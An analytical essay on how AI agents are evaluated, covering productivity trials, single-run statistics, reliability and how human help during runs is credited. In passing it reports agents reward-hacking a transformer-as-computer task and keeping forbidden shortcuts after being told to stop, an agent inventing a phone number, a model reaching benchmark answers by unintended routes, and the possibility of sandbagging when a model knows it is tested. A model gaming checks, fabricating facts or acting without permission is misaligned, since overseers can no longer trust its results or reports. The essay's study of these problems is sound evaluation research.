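Benchmarks and showcases both measure what an agent can do. To learn how it affects the people who use it, researchers need to know how those people would have done without it. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who works with AI or which tasks they may use it for. If the results with and without AI differ by more than chance would explain, AI is the likely cause.

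*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports such a trial, with 153 novices in a real biology laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. AI models already did well on biology benchmarks, so a large benefit seemed possible. Only a handful of people in each group completed the core set of tasks, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the other. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models, but it doesn't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

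*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 software developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to take 24% less time, and after the experiment they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. They were wrong even about the direction of the effect, which should worry anyone who relies on the impressions of people who worked alongside an agent.

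The result is now old, and METR has struggled to update it. In a larger experiment that began later in 2025, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, but neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR explains in *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design* (2026) that the true benefit could well be larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of them held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. If AI helps most on those tasks, the experiment missed some of its largest benefits. Trials like this become harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

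### Cost, speed and saturation

Kapoor and colleagues reply that these improvements cost too much and arrive too late. As agents get better, a convincing sandbox takes more engineering, and eventually using the real environment becomes cheaper as well as more realistic. They cite tests of whether an agent can run a shop, which began as simulations and moved to a real office shop that Anthropic set up with the testing company Andon Labs.

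Whether this is right depends on how many agents one wants to test. OSWorld required building 31 web services, but only once, and testing another agent now costs little more than the model's fees. An open-world evaluation takes little work to set up, but people have to watch and judge every run. It is probably the better choice for a first look at a new ability, while a benchmark is almost certainly better for comparing twenty models.

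Speed is a stronger argument for open-world evaluations. The biology trial took place in the summer of 2025, but its results appeared the following February, and stronger models were available by then. The main App Store run took ten days. Open-world evaluations also become outdated, since publishing a simple app is no longer an interesting test once an agent has done it, but one task is easier to replace than a benchmark of a hundred.

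Better benchmarks have not removed the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Sun and colleagues and the OSWorld team, who built new benchmarks, argue that high scores have overstated what agents can do at work, and Kapoor and colleagues agree. Kapoor and colleagues still value benchmarks that agents have not yet saturated, and they think even saturated ones can measure efficiency and reliability. ShellBench already measures efficiency. On that benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol came within about a point of GPT-6 Astra at roughly a sixth of the cost per attempt.

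## What one or two runs can show

The App Store result rests on one attempt, compared with 84,600 for ShellBench's scores. Kapoor and colleagues expect some readers to dismiss open-world evaluations as unscientific for this reason, and they concede that the limitation is real. How much it matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. One run can be strong evidence that an agent is able to publish an app, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent succeeds. It is also nearly useless for ranking agents, since even knowing that Claude Opus 4.6 usually succeeds would not show that it is better at this than some other model.

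### Whether an agent can do it

One genuine success proves that success is possible, but people usually also want to know whether it was a fluke.

Suppose an agent's success rate on a task is either 50% or 1%. A success in a single run is 50 times more likely at the 50% rate than at the 1% rate. Someone who had thought the 1% rate ten times more likely before the run should therefore now think the 50% rate five times more likely.

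A single failure is much less informative than a single success. It has a probability of 0.99 at the lower rate and 0.5 at the higher one, so it favours the lower rate by only about 2 to 1. It would take six failures in a row to give as much evidence for the lower rate as one success gives for the higher one.

The 50 to 1 ratio depends on the two success rates being compared. If the alternative to 50% is 10%, one success favours the higher rate by only 5 to 1. One success is therefore good evidence against a near-zero success rate, but it does little to show whether the agent succeeds occasionally or regularly.

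The calculation also assumes that evaluators were right to count the run as a success. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a customer who asks an AI travel agent to add a quiet-room request to a hotel booking. The agent checks the reservation and says it has added the request, but the field in the booking is still empty. If evaluators mistook 5% of failures for successes, the ratio would be (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or only about 9 to 1. It is hard to make this mistake with an app that anyone can download from the App Store, which is a good reason to choose tasks whose outcomes outsiders can check.

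### How often it succeeds

A success sets a lower bound on the agent's true success rate. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would give the observed result less than a 5% chance. In a single run, the chance of success is the success rate itself, so one success puts the lower bound at 5%. The published app is therefore compatible with an agent that would fail nineteen times out of twenty.

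Two successes in two runs raise the 95% lower confidence bound on an agent's success rate to 22%, the square root of 0.05. Raising it to 90% would take 29 successes in a row, which would cost $29,000 at $1,000 a run.

Failures are just as inconclusive. If an agent fails both of two runs, its success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 78%, the rate at which two failures would happen 5% of the time ((1 − p)² = 0.05). In CRUX's second study, agents wrote two research papers and the judges rejected both. Even if these count as two attempts at the same task, the result alone doesn't rule out an agent that would usually succeed.

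### Which agent is better

Suppose one agent succeeds 70% of the time and another 50%. If each gets one run, there is a 35% chance that only the better agent succeeds (0.7 × 0.5) and a 15% chance that only the worse one does (0.3 × 0.5). They tie the other 50% of the time. When only one agent succeeds, it is the worse agent 30% of the time.

A common standard for such comparisons is a test that finds a difference between two equally good agents only 5% of the time, and detects the real difference 80% of the time. The number of runs needed for each agent is then

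n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

Here 0.6 is the average of the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. The 186 runs for the two agents would cost about $186,000 at $1,000 a run, compared with about $1,300 on a benchmark that costs $7 a run.

Telling two agents apart takes fewer runs when their success rates are very different. For rates of 10% and 90%, the same formula gives about five runs per agent, although it is only a rough approximation for such small samples. Kapoor and colleagues don't dispute any of this.

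### Attempts that nobody reports

All of these figures assume that readers hear about every attempt. Suppose instead that a team makes 20 attempts and would publish only a success. Readers then learn just that at least one attempt worked. An agent with a 50% success rate is practically certain to manage that, but an agent with a 1% rate also has an 18% chance:

(1 − 0.5²⁰) / (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 1 / 0.182 ≈ 5.5

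The evidence for the higher rate has fallen from 50:1 to about 5.5:1. With 100 attempts, it would be about 1.6:1, and readers would learn almost nothing from the announcement about which rate is right.

If the same team reported that exactly one of its 20 attempts had succeeded, the evidence would instead favor a low success rate, because that result is thousands of times more likely at a 1% success rate than at 50%. A reader who sees only the success can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a true announcement.

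Dry runs can also hide attempts. Kapoor and colleagues made two before the App Store run. Both stopped short of submission, so neither could have led to a published app. A suspicious reader might still count them as attempts that the team would have announced had they worked. With three chances, the ratio becomes (1 − 0.5³) / (1 − 0.99³), or about 29 to 1, which is still strong evidence. Readers can make this correction only because the team disclosed the dry runs. The team also used the dry runs to fix faults in the setup, so the result describes how the agent performed after people had debugged the setup for this task.

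The choice of tasks creates a similar problem. If many teams try something impressive and only the successful ones write about it, the published record will make agents look more capable than they are. CRUX published its second study even though the judges had rejected both papers, which is some evidence that it reports its failures. Companies promoting their own models have less reason to do so.

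### Retries and their cost

Researchers use the term pass@k for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (pass@20 = 1 − 0.95²⁰). Pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, which is p^k for an agent with success rate p. It matters to someone who relies on the agent every day. Even an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

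Retries can turn a poor agent into a fairly dependable source of successes, so a success means little unless we know what it cost. At $1,000 an attempt, an agent with a 50% success rate costs an average of $2,000 per success, while one with a 5% rate costs $20,000. But a less reliable agent can be the better buy if its attempts are cheap enough. If the agent with the 5% rate costs $50 an attempt, $1,000 covers 20 attempts and gives a 64% chance of at least one success, compared with 50% for a single $1,000 attempt by the more reliable agent.

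Kapoor and colleagues ask for success per dollar, but reporting it requires repeated runs, which are too expensive for most open-world evaluations. Evaluators should at least state how many attempts they made, including dry runs and abandoned ones, and their total cost. Otherwise, readers cannot do any of the arithmetic above.

### What happens when agents repeat a task

Where tasks are cheap enough to repeat, best and typical performance turn out to be far apart. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe ThinkingBox's benchmark of 507 office and customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. They had 18 models attempt every task 20 times, with another model playing the customer or employee. An attempt counts as a success only if the records end up exactly as they should, with no unwanted changes. (Some tasks also set conditions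 for the agent's final message.)

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but GPT-6 Astra is much more consistent. It either passed or failed all 20 attempts on about three quarters of the tasks, whereas Kimi-K3 passed 94% of the tasks at least once and only 13% every time. Someone would therefore learn more about whether a task is possible at all from 20 attempts with Kimi-K3. GPT-6 Astra is probably the better choice for doing a task the same way every day, after checking that it can do the task.

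This affects how much an evaluator can learn from a single run. GPT-6 Astra had about 5,900 successful attempts, and 4,620 of them (231 × 20) came from tasks that it always passed. A success chosen at random therefore had a 78% chance of coming from a task that the model always passed, compared with 23% for Kimi-K3. Similarly, about 70% of GPT-6 Astra's failures came from tasks that it never passed, compared with 14% for Kimi-K3.

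The 5% lower bound from one success therefore applies when nothing else is known about the agent. If cheaper tests have already shown that an agent tends to get the same result every time, a success in an expensive test deserves more weight. However, ThinkingBox's tasks are much shorter than publishing an app, and its simulated users always cooperate, so an agent that is consistent in a ten-minute conversation there could still be erratic on a task that takes ten days.

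*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined how much results vary between runs, using 15 models and two benchmarks, GAIA for general assistant tasks and *τ*-bench for customer service. Four of the six authors also worked on the proposal for open-world evaluations, so they almost certainly knew that one success may be unrepresentative. The researchers ran each task five times. Where they could, they set the models' temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. Results still varied, and the researchers point to causes such as rounding differences and server load. Evaluators should therefore expect some variation even when they repeat a run with identical settings.

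Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores the consistency of an agent's results on a task as (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it does each half the time. With five runs per task, a mixed result scores either 0.36 (one or four successes) or 0.04 (two or three). Average scores on the leaderboard range from 0.55 to 0.87, so even the most consistent agent must have had mixed results on roughly 14% to 20% of tasks, and the least consistent on about half or more.

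Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved greatly over 24 months of model releases, while reliability improved only slightly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The overall reliability score also includes how well an agent copes with reworded instructions and how well it detects its own failures, so it doesn't directly measure how often a success will repeat. Their study also predates the newest models in the ThinkingBox study, in which GPT-5.6 Sol got the same result in all 20 attempts on 29% of tasks and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so on 75%. Part of that increase came from tasks the model failed every time, which rose from 67 to 147.

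### Choosing a task where the result would be surprising

Social scientists have argued about samples of one for decades, because they can't repeat events such as revolutions. In *Case Study and Theory in Political Science* (1975), the political scientist Harry Eckstein proposed that a researcher who can study only one case should look for a crucial one, where a theory is either very likely or very unlikely to hold.

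Flyvbjerg (2006) gives an example of a critical case in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*. A clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents cause brain damage in workers. It chose a workplace that followed all the safety rules instead of sampling workplaces at random. If workers there had brain damage from solvents, workers at more careless companies probably did too. If they were healthy, the clinic would have learned little about those companies.

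In *Case Studies*, Levy explains in Bayesian terms that a result shifts beliefs a lot if people thought it unlikely and only a little if they expected it. He calls the reasoning behind the hard case the "Sinatra inference", after the song about New York: if I can make it there, I can make it anywhere. We therefore learn much more when an agent succeeds at a task that looked out of reach, or fails at one that looked easy, than when it succeeds at an easy task or fails at a very hard one.

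The App Store run only partly met this standard. Kapoor and colleagues asked for a simple app, so nobody was surprised that the agent could write it. The paperwork was a better test, because agents had often struggled to operate a screen. But Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the agent never had to deal with a rejection, which may be the hardest part of the process. The run is decent evidence that agents can get a simple app through an uneventful review, and weaker evidence about complicated apps or difficult reviewers. Carlini's compiler, which can compile the Linux kernel, was closer to a hard case in Levy's sense.

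The main difficulty is knowing in advance which cases are hard. Flyvbjerg himself got this wrong. He chose to study the Danish city of Aalborg because he believed rational planning was stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark. He reasoned that if it gave way to power in Aalborg, it would probably do so everywhere. Halfway through, he realised the local chamber of industry and commerce was also unusually powerful. This made Aalborg an extreme case, so he could no longer draw the conclusion he had planned.

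This mistake is even easier to make with agents, because tasks that seem equally hard to a person may not be equally hard for a model. In the ThinkingBox study, Claude Opus 4.6, the model from the App Store run, succeeded in 69% of its attempts at retail tasks but only 8% of its attempts at car insurance tasks, though both are routine customer service. An evaluator who saw it process refunds and assumed it could probably handle insurance claims too would have been wrong. The Sinatra inference depends on a reliable ordering of tasks from easy to hard, which doesn't exist yet for agents.

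Levy adds that the argument works only if the theory makes fairly precise predictions and the researcher specifies beforehand what evidence would count for or against it. Open-world evaluators could meet this condition by publishing their success criterion and how likely they think success is before the run. Otherwise, they could too easily decide afterward that the result surprised them.

### Many observations in one run

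Case-study researchers' second answer to the sample-size objection is that one case contains many observations. Flyvbjerg quotes Donald Campbell, who once dismissed single-case studies as having almost no scientific value but later changed his mind. Campbell argued that an explanation of one case also implies predictions about dozens of its other details, and that a careful researcher drops the explanation unless most of those predictions are right.

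A long agent run has many details to check. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analysed one run from CRUX's second study. The main agent made 554 tool calls, started 79 subagents and went through eight context compactions, in which the scaffold shortens the agent's working record to make room for more. Together, the agents generated almost 13 million tokens. Someone who suspects that the agent loses track of its plan after a compaction can check whether it recovered after each of the eight.

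Steps like these can reveal a lot about how an agent works, but they add little to what is known about its success rate. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the agent must get every one right, with the same independent chance of success each time. One completed run is then 100 successes in a row, which puts the lower bound for a single step at about 97%. At that rate, the chance of completing all 100 steps is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, which is the same bound as before.

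In reality, the steps aren't independent either. The same model takes all of them, in the same scaffold and with the same instructions, and an early decision can shape everything that follows. Survey statisticians have a formula for this situation. If any two of *n* observations have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 554 tool calls would be worth about ten independent observations. Making the run longer would hardly help, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, which in this example is ten. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true value for runs like this. Pilditch and colleagues, who developed their software to make long runs easier to read, acknowledge that it cannot make up for having too few runs.

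A single observation is enough to show that an agent sometimes does something. The invented phone number in the App Store run, for example, shows that the agent was capable of making one up. It is harder to say how often it would do so. The researchers had told the agent that they would judge it on how much avoidable help it needed, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent a number instead of asking for one. The same instruction applied every time the agent decided whether to ask for help, so even a hundred such decisions in one run would not show what it does under a different instruction, though a second run with the instruction changed might.

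## Human help during a run, and who gets the credit

People stepped in five times during the App Store run, and Kapoor and colleagues count only one of those times against the agent. How much we can learn about the agent from the run depends on whether they are right. Help can get an agent past an incidental obstacle, but it can also supply the ability that the test is meant to measure. If a person tells a struggling agent which approach to try, the finished work shows what the two can do together. Kapoor and colleagues accept that it is hard to separate an agent's performance from the help it received, and they recommend recording when, why and how people step in, though this record doesn't settle who deserves the credit.

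### The App Store run in detail

The agent was responsible for everything except the steps that Apple reserves for people, which were setting up the developer account and releasing the approved app to the public. It had administrator rights on its virtual Mac and could see the screen and control the interface. The researchers changed little in OpenClaw. They added a subagent that checked the main agent's output and woke it every five minutes, instead of the default 30, to look for news from Apple. The team checked once a day whether the agent had stalled.

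The eight hours of setup were spent configuring the Mac, the logging and the agent's accounts. The two dry runs stopped before submission to avoid filling Apple's queue with test apps. During these runs, the agent wrote and built the app from the command line and used the browser to log in and fill out forms. When a command hung because macOS was waiting for permission, the agent took a screenshot and clicked "Allow" itself.

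In the run that counted, the agent built an app for breathing exercises. The run cost about $991, nearly all of it for checking on Apple's review. Checking initially cost $35 an hour, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days, but the agent found a cheaper way to check partway through. Nobody had asked it to save money, so it deserves the credit, although the researchers had caused much of the expense by making it check six times as often as the default.

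The finished app works, but its sound toggle does nothing, and the screenshot in its App Store listing has formatting errors. Apple approved it anyway, so App Store approval is weak evidence of quality.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the agent had come close to fully automating the process, so they warned Apple. Their warning depends on how they judged the human help. If people had contributed something scarce, such as expert advice on getting through Apple's review, spammers would need that advice too, and Apple would have less to worry about.

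### Three ways to count the help

The table below shows three ways to score the run. The strict count includes every intervention. The middle count leaves out those that Apple's requirements made necessary. The lenient count, which Kapoor and colleagues use, also leaves out those caused by infrastructure faults.

| What a person did | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved two-factor login dialogs, on which Apple blocks simulated clicks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
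| Logged in to the Apple developer account | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Approved the app's release, to comply with Apple's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Restarted OpenClaw after it crashed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Helped when the agent couldn't find its credentials | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **2** | **1** |

The same run can be reported in three ways. On the strict count, the agent couldn't publish an app without people and needed their help five times. On the middle count, which excludes what Apple requires, it needed help twice. On the lenient count, it needed avoidable help once, which is how the paper's abstract reports the result.

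The strict count is a poor measure of the agent's ability. Apple deliberately prevents software from clicking on certain security dialogs, so any agent in this setup would need a person's help, however capable it was. The count is still useful for judging whether the process can run unattended, which at the time it couldn't.

The login is harder to classify than the table suggests. The April essay lists it among the four interventions that came from Apple's requirements or from flaws in the setup, without explaining which. The May paper describes the same four interventions but names only the dialogs, the release approval and the crash. If the agent could have logged in by itself, the middle count should be three.

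Kapoor and colleagues describe their treatment of the crash as a judgement call. Excusing the crash makes sense if the question is what Claude Opus 4.6 can do. But the model published the app through a scaffold, and anyone who wanted to copy the result would also have to run the model in one. For them, a scaffold that crashes and doesn't recover is a fault in the product.

In the case of the lost credentials, the researchers had already given them to the agent, which later couldn't find them and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing them and completing the two-factor login. The agent didn't try to sign in. It searched its memory and found that a key for Apple's developer interface was still in the hidden folder where it expected it, then used the key to resume checking on the review. Because the agent recovered by a different method from the one suggested, it's unclear whether the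 content of the message mattered or whether any reply would have had the same effect.

Kapoor and colleagues say this was a problem of memory management, not a gap in capability, because the agent could still authenticate once it had the key. Excusing this intervention too, and reporting a count of zero, would be too generous, because keeping track of what it had been given was part of the agent's ten-day task. The intervention probably didn't decide the outcome, however. The agent was already monitoring the review when it got stuck, so Apple could have approved the app anyway. If Apple had rejected the app, an agent without access might not have found out why.

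### What the counts leave out

None of the three counts includes the invented phone number (one from a range reserved for fiction), because nobody intervened. The agent therefore scored better by making up a number than it would have by asking for a real one. Asking would have raised the strict count to six, and the lenient count to two unless the researchers had decided that the request was unavoidable.

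This is a serious weakness in counting interventions. An agent can need less help because it is more capable, or because it guesses when it should ask. Kapoor and colleagues want to add automated monitoring to catch such actions as they happen. That is sensible, but it would make the count harder to interpret, because the agent would appear to need more help each time a person corrected a flagged action. Evaluators could avoid this by also reporting the number of times the agent made something up or went beyond its instructions. For the App Store run, the lenient result would then be one avoidable intervention and one known fabrication.

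### Telling the agent that it is being tested

The researchers' instruction about avoidable help may have encouraged the agent to invent the number. The instruction was part of their response to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. They had decided to tell the agent openly that it was in an evaluation.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by asking 12 models to tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the App Store run, did best with a score of 0.89, and the weakest models scored 0.76. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would give 0.5.

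Kapoor and colleagues thought that a capable model would probably work out that it was being tested, and that future agents might come across their published plans online. Concealment may be easier than they suggest. The models in *EvalDetectBench* were asked directly whether they were being tested, and Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. A submission to the real App Store also offers fewer clues that it is a test than a typical benchmark question does. A better practical reason for disclosing the test was that Kapoor and colleagues could then explain the rules, including that some help, such as solving a CAPTCHA, would not count against the agent. Otherwise, the agent might have avoided asking for help and got stuck on something trivial.

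They also argue that awareness matters much less in a test of ability than in a test of a model's values. A model may behave honestly only because it thinks somebody is watching, which would ruin a test of honesty. But it can't publish an app just by knowing it is being tested, so if it succeeds, it has the ability.

The argument is right about success, if the success is genuine. Li and colleagues note that models may also use their knowledge of being tested to cheat. Cheating has already affected scores for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the App Store run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company slightly lowered its results on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, after better checks found more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. An app that anyone can download is much harder to fake. Failure is less conclusive, because an agent that knows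 it is being tested may sandbag, or deliberately underperform.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on how strongly models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour as mixed. It cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that open-weight reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have a limited effect on what they do in benchmarks. It also cites work in which models reacted more to safety tests than to capability tests, which gives Kapoor and colleagues some support.

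But their argument covers only the main criterion, whether the agent got the app published. Their secondary measure was the number of interventions, and how often an agent asks for help depends on its behaviour as much as its ability. An agent that knows interventions are being counted may well ask for help less often, a problem the main criterion avoids.

The agent might have invented the number anyway. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 is at times "overly agentic" when it codes or operates a computer, and takes risky actions without asking the user's permission. The agent also asked for help with its credentials in the same run, so the instruction hadn't stopped it from asking altogether. Either way, the researchers could easily have improved the instruction by exempting any request for a fact that the agent had never been given, as they had already done for CAPTCHAs.

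### When a person supplies the idea

In the App Store run, nobody had to tell the agent how to build or submit an app. Human advice mattered much more in an experiment that Dimitris Papailiopoulos describes in *Can You Train a Computer?* (2026). Papailiopoulos, a machine learning researcher who co-wrote the proposal for open-world evaluations, asked two coding agents to make a transformer work as a small general-purpose computer. Transformers are the type of neural network behind current language models.

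The computer needed only one instruction, called SUBLEQ. It takes three addresses, *a*, *b* and *c*. It subtracts the number stored at *a* from the number stored at *b*, saves the result at *b*, and jumps to instruction *c* if the result is zero or less. With enough memory, this is enough to write any program. The network would carry out one instruction at a time, and its output would become its next input. Papailiopoulos allowed the agents to train the network or set its weights by hand, but told them not to write the instruction's logic in ordinary code inside it. To pass, the network had to reach 99% accuracy on a series of tests, including programs such as division and square roots.

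Both agents first tried training, which failed, and then took shortcuts. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, surrounded the network with ordinary code that fetched the relevant numbers, rounded the results and determined when to jump. This passed the tests, but the added code did much of the computation. Claude Code set the weights by hand, which was allowed, but it also slipped in ordinary arithmetic. When Papailiopoulos asked whether one of its components belonged in a real transformer, it said that it didn't and rebuilt the network within the rules. The new version passed the tests, but it was not a *trained* computer, which was what he really wanted.

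Papailiopoulos then began steering Codex with about 26 messages over two sessions, most of them managerial, such as "don't quit until it's solved". He sent Claude Code 22 messages in one session. In some, he caught it taking further shortcuts. In another, he asked why it didn't break each number into bytes. Claude Code had been using about 65,000 separate symbols, one for every possible number, and switching to bytes reduced that to 256. He considers this suggestion arguably the most important reason that the training worked.

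The network that Claude Code trained got all of about 3,700 unseen single steps right, as well as more than 99.5% of roughly 800 test runs on programs it had never seen in training. Codex never produced a trained network that met the standard, and it kept its forbidden shortcuts even after explicit instructions to stop.

Kapoor and colleagues write in their survey that both agents failed and reward-hacked when they worked autonomously, and that Claude Code succeeded with human guidance. This summary is fair but leaves out how much the guidance contributed. Papailiopoulos says that he co-designed the solution, while Claude Code did all the engineering and contributed some useful ideas about the order of training. He also says he would reject the comparison between the two agents if he were reviewing it as a paper. Codex was attempting a harder version of the task, with numbers up to about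 eight million, while Claude Code's went no higher than 127. He still concludes that direction helped more than encouragement, which is plausible but rests on the same comparison.

The number of messages would be a misleading measure of help here. Codex received more, but a single question to Claude Code probably helped more than all the encouragement Codex got. It doesn't matter who thought of bytes if the experiment was about whether a transformer can learn to be a computer, but if it was about whether an agent can do research, coming up with that idea was part of what the test should have measured, and the agent can't get full credit for the result.

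### Two questions to ask about each intervention

Evaluators can classify help more usefully by asking what the person supplied. It may have been *access*, such as a click, a restart or a permission; *information* that the agent lacked or had lost; or *judgement*, such as choosing an approach or noticing that something is wrong. They should then ask whether somebody with no expertise, or a simple tool, could have supplied the same thing.

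| Intervention | What the person supplied | Who or what else could have supplied it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approving security dialogs and the app's release | Access | Anyone authorised to use the account |
| Restarting OpenClaw | Access | A short program that restarts it after a crash |
| Responding to the lost credentials | A reminder of information the agent already had | A password manager or a better memory file |
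| Telling Codex not to quit | Encouragement | A program that repeats the message |
| Suggesting bytes to Claude Code | Judgement | Somebody who understands how to train neural networks |

An agent can keep the credit when a person supplied only access that anyone could have given, but it shares the credit with an expert who supplied judgement about the task itself. Giving the agent information is an intermediate case, which depends on what the test is meant to measure. An agent can't be expected to know a phone number that nobody has given it. But if the researchers had told it which of Apple's questionnaires applied to its app, they would have done part of the test for it.

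By this standard, Kapoor and colleagues' interpretation of the App Store run is well supported. None of the five interventions required expertise in app development or in Apple's review process. Their count of one is lenient, but the strict count wouldn't change the conclusion that the agent could handle the substance of the task.

Catching shortcuts is a harder case because it takes judgement, though perhaps not human judgement. Papailiopoulos found that both agents were honest about their shortcuts when he asked, and Codex produced a long list of its own shortcuts. A program could ask the same question after every stage, but that might not have been enough, since Codex could identify the shortcuts and still didn't remove them.

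The same questions apply to help that people give before a run starts, which no count of interventions includes. The accounts and permissions in the App Store run were access. Kapoor and colleagues fixed multiple issues after the dry runs but don't list them, so readers can't tell whether any fix involved judgement about the task. CRUX's second study shows more clearly how a rehearsal can pass human judgement on to an agent. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents in the dry runs committed to an approach too early. For the real runs, the researchers therefore set aside the first 48 hours for exploration before the agent could start writing, though a subagent could waive the rule. A person had spotted the weakness and written a remedy into the setup, but the agents still settled on an approach too early. The researchers also limited themselves to changes that would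 apply to machine learning research in general, which is a good rule because it keeps the answer to a particular question out of the scaffold.

During the runs in that study, the researchers fixed a bug in OpenClaw, gave the agents another 24 hours, and asked them to rewrite their papers to be more readable. The first two interventions provided access and time. The rewrite request provided some judgement, since the agents had not fixed the readability problem themselves, but any reader could have made that request.

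Sometimes the help comes from work people did before the experiment was planned. In February 2026, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, for about $1,100. Kapoor and colleagues note that the project had existing test suites to guide it and that existing software provided much of the functionality. The people who wrote those tests had already decided what a correct result looked like. An agent without the tests would have had a much harder job, even if nobody sent either agent a message during the run.

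Help that anyone could give can also take a lot of time when a task is repeated. A spammer could reuse the setup from the App Store run, but if a person had to spend five minutes per app approving a login or a release, a thousand apps would take about 83 hours. This would slow a spammer down, but the work is unskilled and wouldn't require many people.

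## Judging a result that has no answer key

Even with a full record of who did what, someone still has to decide whether the result is good. That was easy for the App Store run, because Apple either publishes an app or doesn't. There is no similar yes-or-no test for a whole compiler or web browser. Agents wrote one of each in early 2026, and both projects drew admiration and ridicule, largely because people were judging different things.

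### The C compiler

Carlini had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents work in parallel on a C compiler. He asked for one that was written from scratch, had no dependencies, optimised the programs it produced, was compatible with the standard compiler GCC, and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the compiler could build a bootable version of Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites he tried, including GCC's "torture tests", a collection of difficult test programs.

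Within hours of the release, someone complained that the compiler couldn't compile "hello world", a very simple program that the project's own instructions use as their example. *CCC vs GCC* (harshanu.space, 2026) reports that the compiler was searching the wrong folders for two standard files. This setup fault is weak evidence about whether agents can write a compiler, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to use this one.

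The same tester compiled the database program SQLite with both compilers and ran 42 operations on each version. Both gave correct results. GCC's version took 10.3 seconds with optimisation turned off, while the agents' version took over two hours, making it 737 times slower. The 737 figure is accurate but misleading, because one query took about 98% of that time. On the other 41 operations, the agents' version was roughly 10 to 15 times slower.

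harshanu.space explains the slow query as about a billion repetitions of somewhat inefficient code. This can't be the whole explanation, because GCC's version finished the query in 0.047 seconds, far too quickly for a billion repetitions. The two versions were probably doing different amounts of work, which would point to an error in the agents' compiler and not just to slow code.

The tester also failed to build Linux. The agents' compiler processed all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker, the program that joins compiled files together, reported 40,784 errors. Carlini used GCC's assembler and linker for his demonstration video, so the setups may have differed. "It compiles the Linux kernel" can mean that the compiler translates every file or that the build produces a working kernel, and only the first was true for this tester.

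Other reviewers examined the compiler as experts in the field. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) tested rarely used features of the language and found that the compiler handled many of them. But it also accepted programs that a C compiler must reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures. A test suite of only valid programs would never expose this. Chris Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, considered the project a milestone. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He found nothing new in the design, and several choices suggested to him that the agents had been working to pass the tests.

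These verdicts hardly contradict each other, because they answer different questions.

| Question | Evidence | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can agents keep a large, well-specified project coherent for two weeks? | The compiler handles real programs such as SQLite. | Yes, with very good tests to guide them |
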